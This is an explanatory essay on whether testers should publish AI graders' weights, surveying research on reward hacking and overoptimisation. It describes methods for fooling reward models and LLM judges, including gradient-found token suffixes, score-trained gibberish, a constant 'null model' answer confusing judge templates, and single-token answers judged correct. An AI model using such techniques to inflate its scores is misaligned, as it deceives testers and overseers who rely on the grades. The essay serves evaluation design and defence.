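# Publishing an AI grader's weights: inspection and independence against the risk of tuning to the grader

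## What a grader is and what publishing its weights gives away

A grader (or evaluator) is an AI model that scores or ranks the outputs of other AI systems. Testing bodies use graders to compare chatbots, companies use them to choose between versions of a product, and developers train systems to score well on them. A grader's weights are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has them can run the grader, study it, and calculate how its score responds to small changes in an answer. If a tester publishes the weights, outsiders can rerun verdicts and look for faults. Developers can also use the weights to tune their systems to the grader, which may raise scores without improving the systems.

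Testers use models as graders because free text is hard to mark in any other way. A multiple-choice test needs only an answer key, but a question about chest pain has many good answers in many wordings. People can judge such answers, but they are slow and often disagree. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a project to build open medical models, drew on 1,325 pairs of answers that at least two clinicians had compared. Two clinicians judging the same pair agreed with a kappa of 0.223, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model matched the clinicians' most common verdict slightly better than an individual clinician did (0.361 against 0.309). The proxy score is the score the grader gives, and true quality is what the tester wants to measure. Human ratings only estimate true quality, though they are usually the best estimate available.

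Graders come in three main kinds. A reward model learns from human preferences to give each answer a single score, which developers normally use as a training target. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of eight reward models with public weights, trained on 26 million pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one. Training adjusts the score r so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). A lead of one point then means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 4 on its own doesn't indicate quality.

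An LLM judge is a language model that a tester prompts or fine-tunes to grade answers in words, points or pairwise choices. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, to grade answers on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents such a judge as a function R = P_θ(X, C), where X is the answer or answers being judged, R is the verdict, θ is the weights, and C is the context (instructions, criteria and examples).

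Learned metrics are neural networks that predict the quality rating a person would give. The best known, COMET, scores a machine translation using the source sentence, the translation and a human reference translation. Older metrics such as chrF only count overlapping strings of characters.

### What a tester can publish or withhold

The weights θ are one item among several, and a tester can decide on each separately.

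| Item | What a developer gains from it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Weight access: unlimited private scoring, plus gradients, which show how to change an output so that its score rises |
| Grading prompt and rubric | The exact criteria to write towards, and the means to imitate the grader with another model |
| Test items | The chance to practise on the questions, or to train on them by accident |
| Individual scores | Feedback on which outputs did well; a developer who can submit outputs at will and see their scores has score access |
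| Validation data | Human ratings beside the grader's scores, and so a list of the places where they differ |

Publishing test items risks contamination, in which the items enter a model's training data. To guard against this, testers use held-out items, which they keep from developers until the final measurement. They can hold out a grader in the same way.

Validation data may be risky to publish, even though it looks harmless. Liu and colleagues checked their reward model against human-labelled pairs, found the ones it got wrong, and collected more training data resembling them to repair it. A developer with the same list could instead use it to find where high scores are easy to get.

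In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content includes the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an output is right, and the method of adding up the results. The design covers what the test should measure and the evidence that it does. They want to keep the content private and make the design public. A grader model decides whether an output is right, so their scheme would keep it private but make public the studies comparing it with human raters.

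In practice, testers often have less choice than this suggests. A tester that uses an off-the-shelf open model as judge gives away the weights by naming the model. If the judge is a commercial model behind an interface, only the provider has the weights, but anyone who pays and knows the prompt has score access. A tester that trains its own grader can choose whether to publish the weights. The AILuminate safety benchmark, for example, withholds its evaluator.

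### Why it matters whether the grader stays fixed

Publication also keeps the grader from changing, since nobody can quietly alter copies that others already hold. Hosted graders do change. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models on one commercial platform mark student essays. Severity shifted in all five comparisons between an older and a newer version, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, and the provider closed access to one model halfway through. When *QuantiBias* (2026) had a hosted judge rescore the same 75 answers a day later, 24 changed category. The likely cause was an automatic update to the program that sent the requests, which added about 520 tokens before the prompt. Fixed weights would not have prevented that, so the prompt and the surrounding software have to stay fixed too.

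Changing a grader's weights can change how it ranks work, which is worse than raising or lowering every score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, scored research proposals with successive versions of three open models. Between Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2, 59% of the selection in the top 30% changed, and the newer version gave a single score to 93% of the proposals. They distinguish a shift of the whole scale, which a tester can correct, from a change of order, which requires rescoring everything. A judge that can no longer tell proposals apart should not be used.

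Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran into a related problem when they replaced HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, with Gemma. The same model scored 6.9 points higher than its developer had reported, 11.6 points higher on the hard questions, and 6.4 points lower on a subset with broader criteria, so no single correction would fix all three differences. Keeping the same grader avoids these shifts in scores, although *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) shows that a judge held to one version still varies between repeated runs. But if the grader stays the same, a trick that raises the score this month will also raise it next year.

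### Four ways of tuning to a grader

Tuning to the grader means changing a system by training, data filtering, prompt search or output selection so that the grader scores it higher. For example, a company might offer a chatbot that advises tenants in disputes with their landlords. A testing body ranks such chatbots with a grader whose weights are public. Nobody has noticed that the grader gives extra credit to any answer that cites a section of the law, even if the section doesn't apply.

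The company could use the grader to train its chatbot. The chatbot answers thousands of practice questions, the grader scores each answer, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Before long the chatbot cites the law in every reply. Many of the citations are appropriate, because good answers to legal questions often cite the law.

Or the company could use the grader to filter its training data. It scores 100,000 old replies by human advisers, keeps the 10,000 with the highest scores and fine-tunes the chatbot on those. The retained replies cite more law than the discarded ones, so the chatbot learns to cite more law even though the grader never scores any of the chatbot's answers.

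Prompt search changes the chatbot's standing instructions but not its weights. The company tries 200 versions of the instructions and keeps the one with the highest average score, which happens to tell the chatbot to always name the relevant statute. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a real search like this on legal questions. Prompts tuned to a strict judge tended to overfit, while prompts tuned to a lenient judge carried over better to strict judges. Researchers call it transfer when tuning to one grader also raises the score on another.

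Finally, the company could have the chatbot write sixteen answers to each question and show the tenant only the one the grader scores highest. Engineers call this best-of-N selection. It doesn't change the chatbot itself, so if the company removes the grader, tenants will get the same kind of answers as before.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call it metric interference when the same grader, or a related one, is used both to tune a system and to evaluate it. They tried two of the four methods on English-to-Chinese translation. Filtering training data with a relative of COMET improved the system on every metric they checked, including string-matching ones. Using COMET to choose among twenty candidate translations raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 and lowered chrF, which measures string overlap, from 43.2 to 39.8. A good translation can score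 badly on string overlap, but they found similar distortions when they compared COMET with human scores.

### Gaming, improvement and intent

Tuning can make a system better. Suppose tuning raises the tenant chatbot's score from 6.0 to 7.5, and experienced housing advisers, marking on the same scale, would rate it one point higher than before. The remaining half point is gaming, which is the part of a score gain from tuning that brings no gain in true quality. Overoptimisation is tuning so far that true quality falls while the proxy score still rises.

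Researchers can rarely measure true quality, so they estimate gaming with a second grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the scores of the judge used in training and those of a stronger judge from another model family. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) applied a similar check to two prompt-search methods guided by the same judge, and the better method stayed ahead under judges from other families. That result supports the ranking of the two methods, but it doesn't show how much of either method's gain was real, and the check misses any error the judges share.

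When longer answers score higher, it is hard to tell gaming from improvement. The MeditronFO version of one 70-billion-parameter model scored 49.3% on HealthBench against 39.4% for the original, and its answers averaged 5,061 characters against 3,250. After a standard adjustment that deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, the lead shrank from 10.0 points to 4.6. Tuning to the grader did not cause the difference, because the developers had trained on another model's answers and not on the grader, but a developer who had tuned to it would have the same difficulty interpreting the score. The largest gains were in completeness. A fuller answer can help a patient, but it can also make the most important sentence harder to find. The adjustment deducts points for length whether or not the additional text is useful.

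A team that studies the grader's faults and writes answers to exploit them is cheating, but a team may inadvertently end up with much the same system by keeping whichever version scores best, without trying to exploit any fault. Many cases fall between these two. For example, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that developers can run an open benchmark privately under various prompts and scoring settings until they get a favourable score.

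Search engines are the hard case. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes builders who put an LLM judge inside their systems to reorder results, and human assessors confirm that the results improve. If a leaderboard scores those systems with the same judge, its scores partly reflect which systems contain the judge. This makes the leaderboard less reliable, but a rule against cheating would not cover the builders, who may know about the problem and still be serving their users well.

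### The argument against publication

The case for keeping a grader's weights private has five premises.

1. The grader errs: it scores some outputs higher than they deserve.
2. Optimisation against the grader finds those errors.
3. Holding the weights makes this markedly easier than it would otherwise be.
4. Developers have reason to tune to the grader, and they do.
5. Withholding the weights would prevent much of this tuning.

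Therefore, publishing the weights lowers the value of the grader's scores.

Nobody seriously disputes that AI graders make mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), by Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, found that changing one important fact in each of a model's answers lowered an LLM judge's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Judges have improved since, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) still describes one that gave four points out of five to a program that would exhaust its memory and crash under sustained load, which a human expert gave two. Better models will remove only some of these errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes graders that misapply a rubric from graders that correctly apply an incomplete one, and a stronger grader doesn't fix an incomplete rubric.

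An experiment in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) is relevant to the next two premises. A model wrote eight short programs in each of twelve rounds, and the two best from each round were the starting points for the next. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from an LLM judge, set up as the judge's public documentation recommends. On one task, 90 of 96 programs in the first run and 93 in the second scored well but failed held-out tests. The judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks.

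The result is striking, but it came from one of four tasks. On a second task the faults appeared and later disappeared, and the other two showed none. Selection may also have had little left to find. Only three programs in the second run lacked the fault, so at least five of the first eight must already have had it. The result bears on premise 3 because the search used only the judge's scores, not its weights, which are not public.

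Premises 3 and 5 therefore need separate evidence. Even if the weights make tuning much easier, withholding them could prevent little of it, because developers might get most of what they want from score access, or tune to another public grader and rely on the gains transferring to this one. Premise 4 is partly about incentives and partly about what has actually happened, and good evidence for the incentives would not establish what has happened.

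The argument also concludes only that a published grader's scores are less reliable than they would be if the same grader were kept private. How much less depends on the strength of each premise. Even if the argument is sound, it leaves open whether the loss outweighs the benefits of publication. Outsiders with the weights can find the grader's errors, rerun its verdicts, and keep using it after the tester changes its mind or closes down. In the tenant example, one of them might have noticed the grader's bias toward statutes before any company trained on it.

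## How optimisation separates a grader's score from real quality

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For an AI grader, this means that the grader makes errors and optimising against it finds them (premises 1 and 2). The harm depends on the kind of error and how hard anyone optimises.

### Random and systematic errors

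Suppose a grader's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus some random noise. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of sixteen answers tends to get one that is good but whose score was also raised by noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that if quality and noise both follow a bell curve, the share of any gain in score that reflects better quality is, on average, V / (V + W), where V is the variance (spread) of true quality and W is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real and half is noise. Even so, picking from more answers never lowers the expected quality of the chosen one.

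Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because a system can learn the behaviour they reward. The tenant chatbot, for example, can learn to cite a statute in every reply. Gao and colleagues give answer length as another example. If longer answers were always better in the grader's training data, the grader may keep rewarding length after it has stopped improving answers. Tuning pushes the system towards answers unlike any in that data, where the grader's scores are least reliable.

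Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted systematic errors in a judge. One LLM judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, a blessing, or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the combined score, with one feature at a time and on two datasets, and tracked the rubric score separately. In six of the eight runs, the combined score kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted error, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

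The model exploited some errors much sooner than others. On the instruction-following data, it began exploiting the favoured words at about step 116 and self-praise at about step 478. The errors it exploited early involved features that its successful answers already tended to have, so ordinary learning may have made those features more common. In the other two runs the model never exploited the error, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced the rewarded feature too rarely to discover the bonus. Premise 2 therefore needs qualifying, because optimisation exploits errors that the system's own answers happen to trigger and can miss the rest for a long time.

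Prompt search can find such errors without any training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automated search that found a fixed preamble full of keywords that raised a judge's scores. The preamble had no real content, but it raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%.

### Measuring the gap with a gold grader

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a score drifts from true quality, but this would have taken far more human ratings than they could afford. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold grader. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and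 used the gold grader to measure how the quality of its answers had changed.

They used two of the optimisation methods open to the tenant company, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning (training on the grader's scores). Both methods need only the proxy's scores, not its gradients, so the results are evidence for premise 2 but not for premise 3.

To put the results on one axis, they needed a measure of how much optimisation had taken place. They used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after tuning. If every answer the system now gives is ten times as likely as it used to be, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 (all logarithms here are natural). If nothing has changed, it is zero. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

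KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of n soon adds about 0.7, whether it takes n from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Gao and colleagues define d as the square root of the KL divergence, so d is a distance from the starting system. They found that these two curves fitted the change in the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

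Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it back down. Gao and colleagues fitted both numbers to the data, and the values differ between the two methods. They chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

In the reinforcement learning curve, log d replaces d inside the brackets. A logarithm grows slowly, so the downturn comes at a much greater distance. Reinforcement learning is no safer for this, because it moves the system further for the same gain in score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. A tester therefore can't apply one limit on KL divergence to every method of tuning.

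### A worked example

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration, the best-of-n curve becomes d(1 − 0.25d), or d − 0.25d². The first term is a benefit that grows in proportion to distance. The second is a loss that grows with the square of distance, so it starts small and eventually catches up. At d = 1 the benefit is 1 and the loss is 0.25, so the net gain is 0.75. At d = 2 the benefit is 2 and the loss is 1, so the net gain is 1. At d = 3 the loss reaches 2.25 and the net gain falls back to 0.75. At d = 4 the benefit and loss are equal, so the net gain is zero.

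The peak is at d = α / 2β = 2, where the gain from one more step equals the loss. The KL formula converts each distance into a number of samples.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these numbers, choosing from 16 answers gets 90% of the available improvement, and getting the last tenth takes 147. Quality then declines slowly, losing a quarter of the gain by 22,000 answers. The last row is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000 answers, where d is about 3.2. A developer using best-of-n alone would be unlikely to get far past the peak on this curve, if only because of the expense, but training can move a system much further.

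The curves show averages over many questions, and results on single questions are less regular. Gao and colleagues give the example of one of their smaller proxies scoring answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, "A sponge" scored highest. Among a hundred, the highest scorer was a passage about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 against 0.23 for "A sponge", but a gold score of −0.34 against 0.48.

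### What makes a grader last longer

Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

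Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and found a clearer rule for data. Their gold grader had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. In their theoretical model, the gain in true quality can't exceed a constant times the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Moving the system further is pointless once the comparisons hold no more information about which answers are better. In the experiments, the best gain that best-of-n could reach closely followed the square root of that logarithm, which rises by only 40% when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000. A tester that plans to publish a grader can add some durability by collecting more data, but each further improvement takes far more data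 than the last.

A grader's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will hold up once it is published and developers train against it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained LLM judges to compare short stories, using a judge with 32 billion parameters as the gold grader. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold grader more often than judges that answered directly. But when the judges were used to train a story-writing model, the direct judges led to a higher peak in gold-rated quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. With one reasoning judge, the story-writing model's rating rose to 803 on a chess-style scale, then fell to 501 with further training. An intermediate version of that judge, with 79.2% accuracy, was a better training target than the final version, with 82.3%. The researchers had also trained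 the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of the system being optimised. The larger one started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If that held generally, a leaderboard on which everyone tuned equally hard might keep roughly the right order even if every score were inflated. The order would be most distorted if some developers tuned much harder than others. But two sizes are too few to rely on, and developers have no reason to tune equally hard.

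### Results with checkable answers

Researchers can check answers to mathematics and programming problems directly, so they don't need a gold grader. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers to each problem with six public reward models, including four from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. The higher average favours correct answers when the top-scoring answer is picked from a few, but among thousands the highest scores come from the group with the wider spread. When that group is the wrong answers, accuracy rises at first and then falls as the number of answers grows.

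If both groups of scores follow bell curves, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at around

n = exp(m² / 2s²)

where m is the difference between the two average scores and s is the difference between their standard deviations (their typical spreads). If m is 1 and s is 0.5, this happens at about 7 answers. If s is 0.25, it takes about 3,000. A modest difference in spread therefore decides whether a developer meets the problem immediately or practically never.

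Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, reached a more reassuring result. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with up to 32 answers per question, and found that declines were rare and confined to code generation. In a separate mathematics test with 256 answers per question, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline with any of four reward models when the models were given the question. When the researchers withheld the question, accuracy with one of the models peaked at four answers and was six percentage points lower by 256. The two studies can both be right, because a decline that starts after a few thousand answers wouldn't appear with only 32, and an average over many problems can hide declines on some of them.

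Gui and colleagues also found that random error can make a grader fail under heavy selection, even if the grader has no learnable bias. More selection never lowers quality if the noise follows a bell curve and is equally strong for good and bad answers. But if the noise occasionally produces enormous errors, more selection eventually brings quality back to the starting average, because the winning answer is the one with the largest error. And if the grader is least consistent on bad answers, even bell-curve noise can push quality below that of random choice.

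### Retraining the grader

Developers often respond to overoptimisation by collecting fresh preferences on the tuned system's answers, training a new grader on them and optimising again. Engineers call this iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It helps because the new grader is trained on the strange answers that the old one overrated. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that covering the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new grader for each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k, provided that α and β stay the same from round to round.

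Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this for four rounds, using small models and a gold grader with 7 billion parameters. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every method they tried. The best results came from pooling the preferences from all rounds and restarting each round from the original system. Continuing from the previously tuned system was risky, because systems that had learned to exploit one grader were hard to repair with the next. In one set-up, the average gold score stayed at or below zero throughout the third and fourth rounds.

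A tester that publishes a grader and keeps it fixed can't repair it by retraining. Publishing a retrained version every few months would cause the shifts in scores that a fixed grader avoids.

### Higher scores and better systems

Tuning to an imperfect grader improves the system at first, and human ratings support this at least for very light tuning. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took existing texts that several people had rated and gave more weight to those with high proxy scores. In one test, where the proxy was an LLM judge (GPT-4o) scoring summaries, this raised the average human rating by 0.068 points. With d as defined above, their formula for the gain is Ad + Bd², which has the same shape as the best-of-n curve. They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the gains on the rest with small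 errors. But their main tests stopped at a KL divergence of 0.1 and some went on to 0.2, while choosing the better of two answers already produces a divergence of 0.19.

A rise in a grader's score therefore doesn't prove gaming. In the worked example, a developer who chooses from 6 answers and one who chooses from 22,000 end up with almost the same true quality. Their scores would be far apart, because in the experiments of Gao and colleagues the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d. The second developer would also outscore a third who chose from 147 answers and had the best system of the three. A tester who saw only the scores would rank the three systems wrongly and couldn't tell which gains were real.

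Premise 2 needs a qualification for the same reason. Optimisation exploits a grader's errors, but it also produces real improvements, usually first. The argument against publication holds only if developers tune hard enough for the errors to matter, or if some tune so much more than others that the ranking is distorted.

### The limits of a gold grader

Much of this evidence uses a model in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out one source of overoptimisation, the difference between the labels and what people really want. In their riddle example, the proxy picked a description of a pothole from 30,000 answers, and the gold grader scored it at 0.55, above the 0.48 it had given the sponge. Heavy selection had improved the answer by the gold grader's measure, though most people would disagree.

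Errors that the proxy and the gold grader share will usually make gaming look smaller than it is. In one setting Raychev and colleagues studied, 94% of the stories shared the same opening line when the gold grader rated the writer highest. When they used a different, larger judge to compare stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from the direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases. That is too close to even to confirm the advantage measured with the gold grader. The larger judge came from the same model family, so its errors may not have been independent either.

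The size of the models could bias the results in the other direction, because many of the proxies in the 2022 experiments were tiny by present standards and larger proxies held up better. With a current grader, real quality may therefore peak later than those curves suggest. Later researchers have found the same rise and fall in other settings. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it also occurs when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The shape of the curve is therefore much better established than the position of its peak. To locate the peak for a particular grader, a tester would have to tune a system against it well past mild improvement and have people rate the answers along the way.

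## What access to the weights adds to access to the scores

Developers can find a grader's errors without its weights. Gao and colleagues showed this with searches that used only a proxy's scores. Premise 3 therefore depends on how much easier the weights make the search, and premise 5 depends on how much of the search a developer could still do without them.

### Four levels of access

A developer with no access knows, at most, that the tester uses some language model as a grader. A developer in a slightly better position has the weights of a similar public grader, perhaps a smaller model from the same family. The two higher levels are access to the scores from the tester's grader and access to its weights.

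| Access | Search it allows | Cost | What the tester can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tricks that already work on other graders | Almost nothing | The final submission |
| A similar public grader | Any search, in the hope that the result transfers | Computing time | The final submission |
| Score access | Trial and error, or training on the scores | A fee or part of a quota for each score | Every query, if the tester runs the grader |
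| Weight access | All of these, plus gradient search on the grader itself | Computing time | The final submission |

A grader may return the probability behind its verdict, a whole number, or a single average over hundreds of answers. A search for high-scoring answers needs more queries when each one reveals less. If the tester's grader is a commercial model, a developer can send queries straight to the provider, so the tester may not see them.

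Access to the weights adds gradients and unlimited private scoring. The two are easy to confuse because publishing the weights provides both. Without gradients, a developer has to try a change and see how it affects the score.

### Gradient search compared with training on scores

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tried both kinds of search on process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution from 0 to 1. They tested three graders with public weights, two from Skywork (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and one from Qwen (7 billion).

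The researchers' first tier of tests can be prepared without access to the grader. They had GPT-4o edit solutions and measured how the scores of the two larger graders changed. Rewording a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1, as it should. Adding a false assumption to the reasoning lowered the Qwen grader's score by 0.78 on average, but the Skywork grader's by 0.15. Deleting the question lowered the scores by only 0.07 and 0.20, although a grader can hardly check a solution without knowing the problem.

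In the second tier, the researchers took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, and used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the score when added. With the smaller Skywork grader, the average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954. The same tokens also worked on problems the search had not used, raising the average for eight solutions to the next year's problems from 0.305 to 0.924.

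The other two graders were much more resistant. The larger Skywork grader's average score rose from 0.287 to at most 0.352, and the Qwen grader's fell from 0.658 to 0.437 with 100 added tokens. Tiwari and colleagues think this is because the Qwen grader gives a solution the score of its worst step, so raising one step's score does little to raise the solution's score.

In the third tier, the researchers used only the scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to write solutions that scored well. With the smaller Skywork grader, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while no more than 4% of the answers were correct. With the Qwen grader, the average score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had stopped attempting the problems and answered each one with a sentence promising to solve it, which the grader did not flag as a mistake.

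The Qwen grader resisted gradient search but failed completely when a model trained on its scores. The two methods differed in more than their access to the weights. Gradient search could only add tokens to a flawed solution, while training could change the whole answer. Even so, the result shows that resisting gradient search is weak evidence that a grader is safe to optimise against.

Training on scores also revealed preferences that the first tier had missed. When the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average score from the smaller Skywork grader fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. Rewording ordinary solutions had little effect on the larger Skywork grader's scores, so a tester who had run only the first tier might have concluded that style didn't matter.

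The accuracy figures are less informative than they look, because AIME problems are so hard for a model of this size that it might not have improved much even with a perfect grader. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran the missing comparison on school-level problems, training two small models either on scores from LLM judges or on rewards for correct answers. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. With the judges' scores, average accuracy on held-out problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the twelve pairings of model and judge. With rewards for correct answers, the larger model improved by 5.4 points, but the smaller one still showed no clear gain.

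A judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 57% of the smaller model's held-out answers before training and 91% after it, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. For a judge with 7 billion parameters from the same family, acceptance rose less, from 47% to 58%, and accuracy was unchanged. In one of Wang's examples of a wrong answer it accepted, every step was right except the last addition, so a tester who skimmed the answers would probably not notice the error.

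### Nonsense that outscores GPT-5

Scores alone are also enough to find large errors in a strong grader. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. They trained a language model to earn high scores, but scrambled everything it wrote before the grader scored it, so the search covered nonsensical texts that no person would write.

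GPT-5's answers to the test questions scored +17.48 on average. The nonsense averaged +33.64 with one way of scrambling and +43.78 with another, and all 800 outputs from the second scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question. A lead of 16 points on a reward model's scale implies that about one person in ten million would prefer GPT-5's answer to the nonsense.

Training found particular kinds of nonsense that the grader rated highly. The grader doesn't reward nonsense in general, since random tokens scored −3.42 and the scrambled text scored −18.15 before training began. The method also worked on a second grader, built on a Qwen model, where the nonsense averaged +16.86 and +14.81, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5.

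These results are strong evidence that a developer can find a grader's worst errors without gradients, but much weaker evidence about whether withholding the weights would have stopped the search. Each training step used 512 scores, and one pass through the 10,000 practice questions used 80,000. The grader's weights are public, so anyone can collect that many scores without paying a fee, reaching a limit or leaving a record. A developer with only score access would have to send a tester tens of thousands of pages of obvious gibberish, and the tester could detect the search by looking at them.

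Zhang and colleagues also used the grader's tokeniser, the table that converts text into numbered tokens. It normally comes with the weights, but a developer who knew the model family could probably find it elsewhere.

Weights also give a developer the grader's probability for every possible next word, which hosted models rarely return. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) used these probabilities to find short strings that six open judges would accept as correct answers. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one string worked on more than 90% of the questions. The search didn't use gradients, which made the strings harder to spot. Text from gradient attacks typically has a perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is to a language model) between a million and a hundred million, so a simple filter can catch it. The *AdvJudge-Zero* strings had perplexities between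 1 and 100, much like ordinary writing.

### A constant answer at the top of the leaderboard

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could get high scores from a leading commercial judge without its weights. The researchers entered a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compared each entry's answers with those of a reference model, the null model had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%, against 57.5% for the best verified entry. It also came out slightly ahead on Arena-Hard-Auto (83.0 against 82.6) and well ahead on MT-Bench (9.55 against 8.96 out of 10).

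The researchers knew the grading template, the standard text into which the benchmark inserts the answers, but they had no access to the weights and didn't use the test questions. Answers that consisted only of self-praise and were the same for every question won less than 1% of the comparisons. A handmade text that confused the judge about where the competing answers began and ended won 76.8%. An automated search raised this to 86.5%, using 384 rounds on ten practice questions, or at least 3,840 judgements. The search relied on the probability that the judge gave to each verdict, so it would have been harder if the judge had returned only the name of the winner.

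If developers can query the grader freely, a tester gains little by withholding the questions or the exact prompt. In experiments with a Llama-3 judge, a search that used the real test questions reached 99.8%, and one that used only practice questions still reached 95.4%. A search that used paraphrased templates reached 92.1% when tested on the official one.

These judges are now several generations old, and anyone reading the submission would notice that every answer was the same. But the researchers also attached their text to real answers from GPT-3.5, which raised GPT-3.5's win rate above 90% with Llama-3 judges. An automated leaderboard could accept those answers without anyone reading far enough to find the added text.

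### Tuning to one grader and submitting to another

A developer without access to the weights or scores can only hope that what works on one grader will work on another. Some weaknesses are so common that the developer wouldn't need to search for them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested answers with no content, including single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. GPT-4o marked such answers correct up to 35% of the time. Judges that the researchers had trained to reject these answers accepted almost none, so a tester that knows about a common weakness can often remove it.

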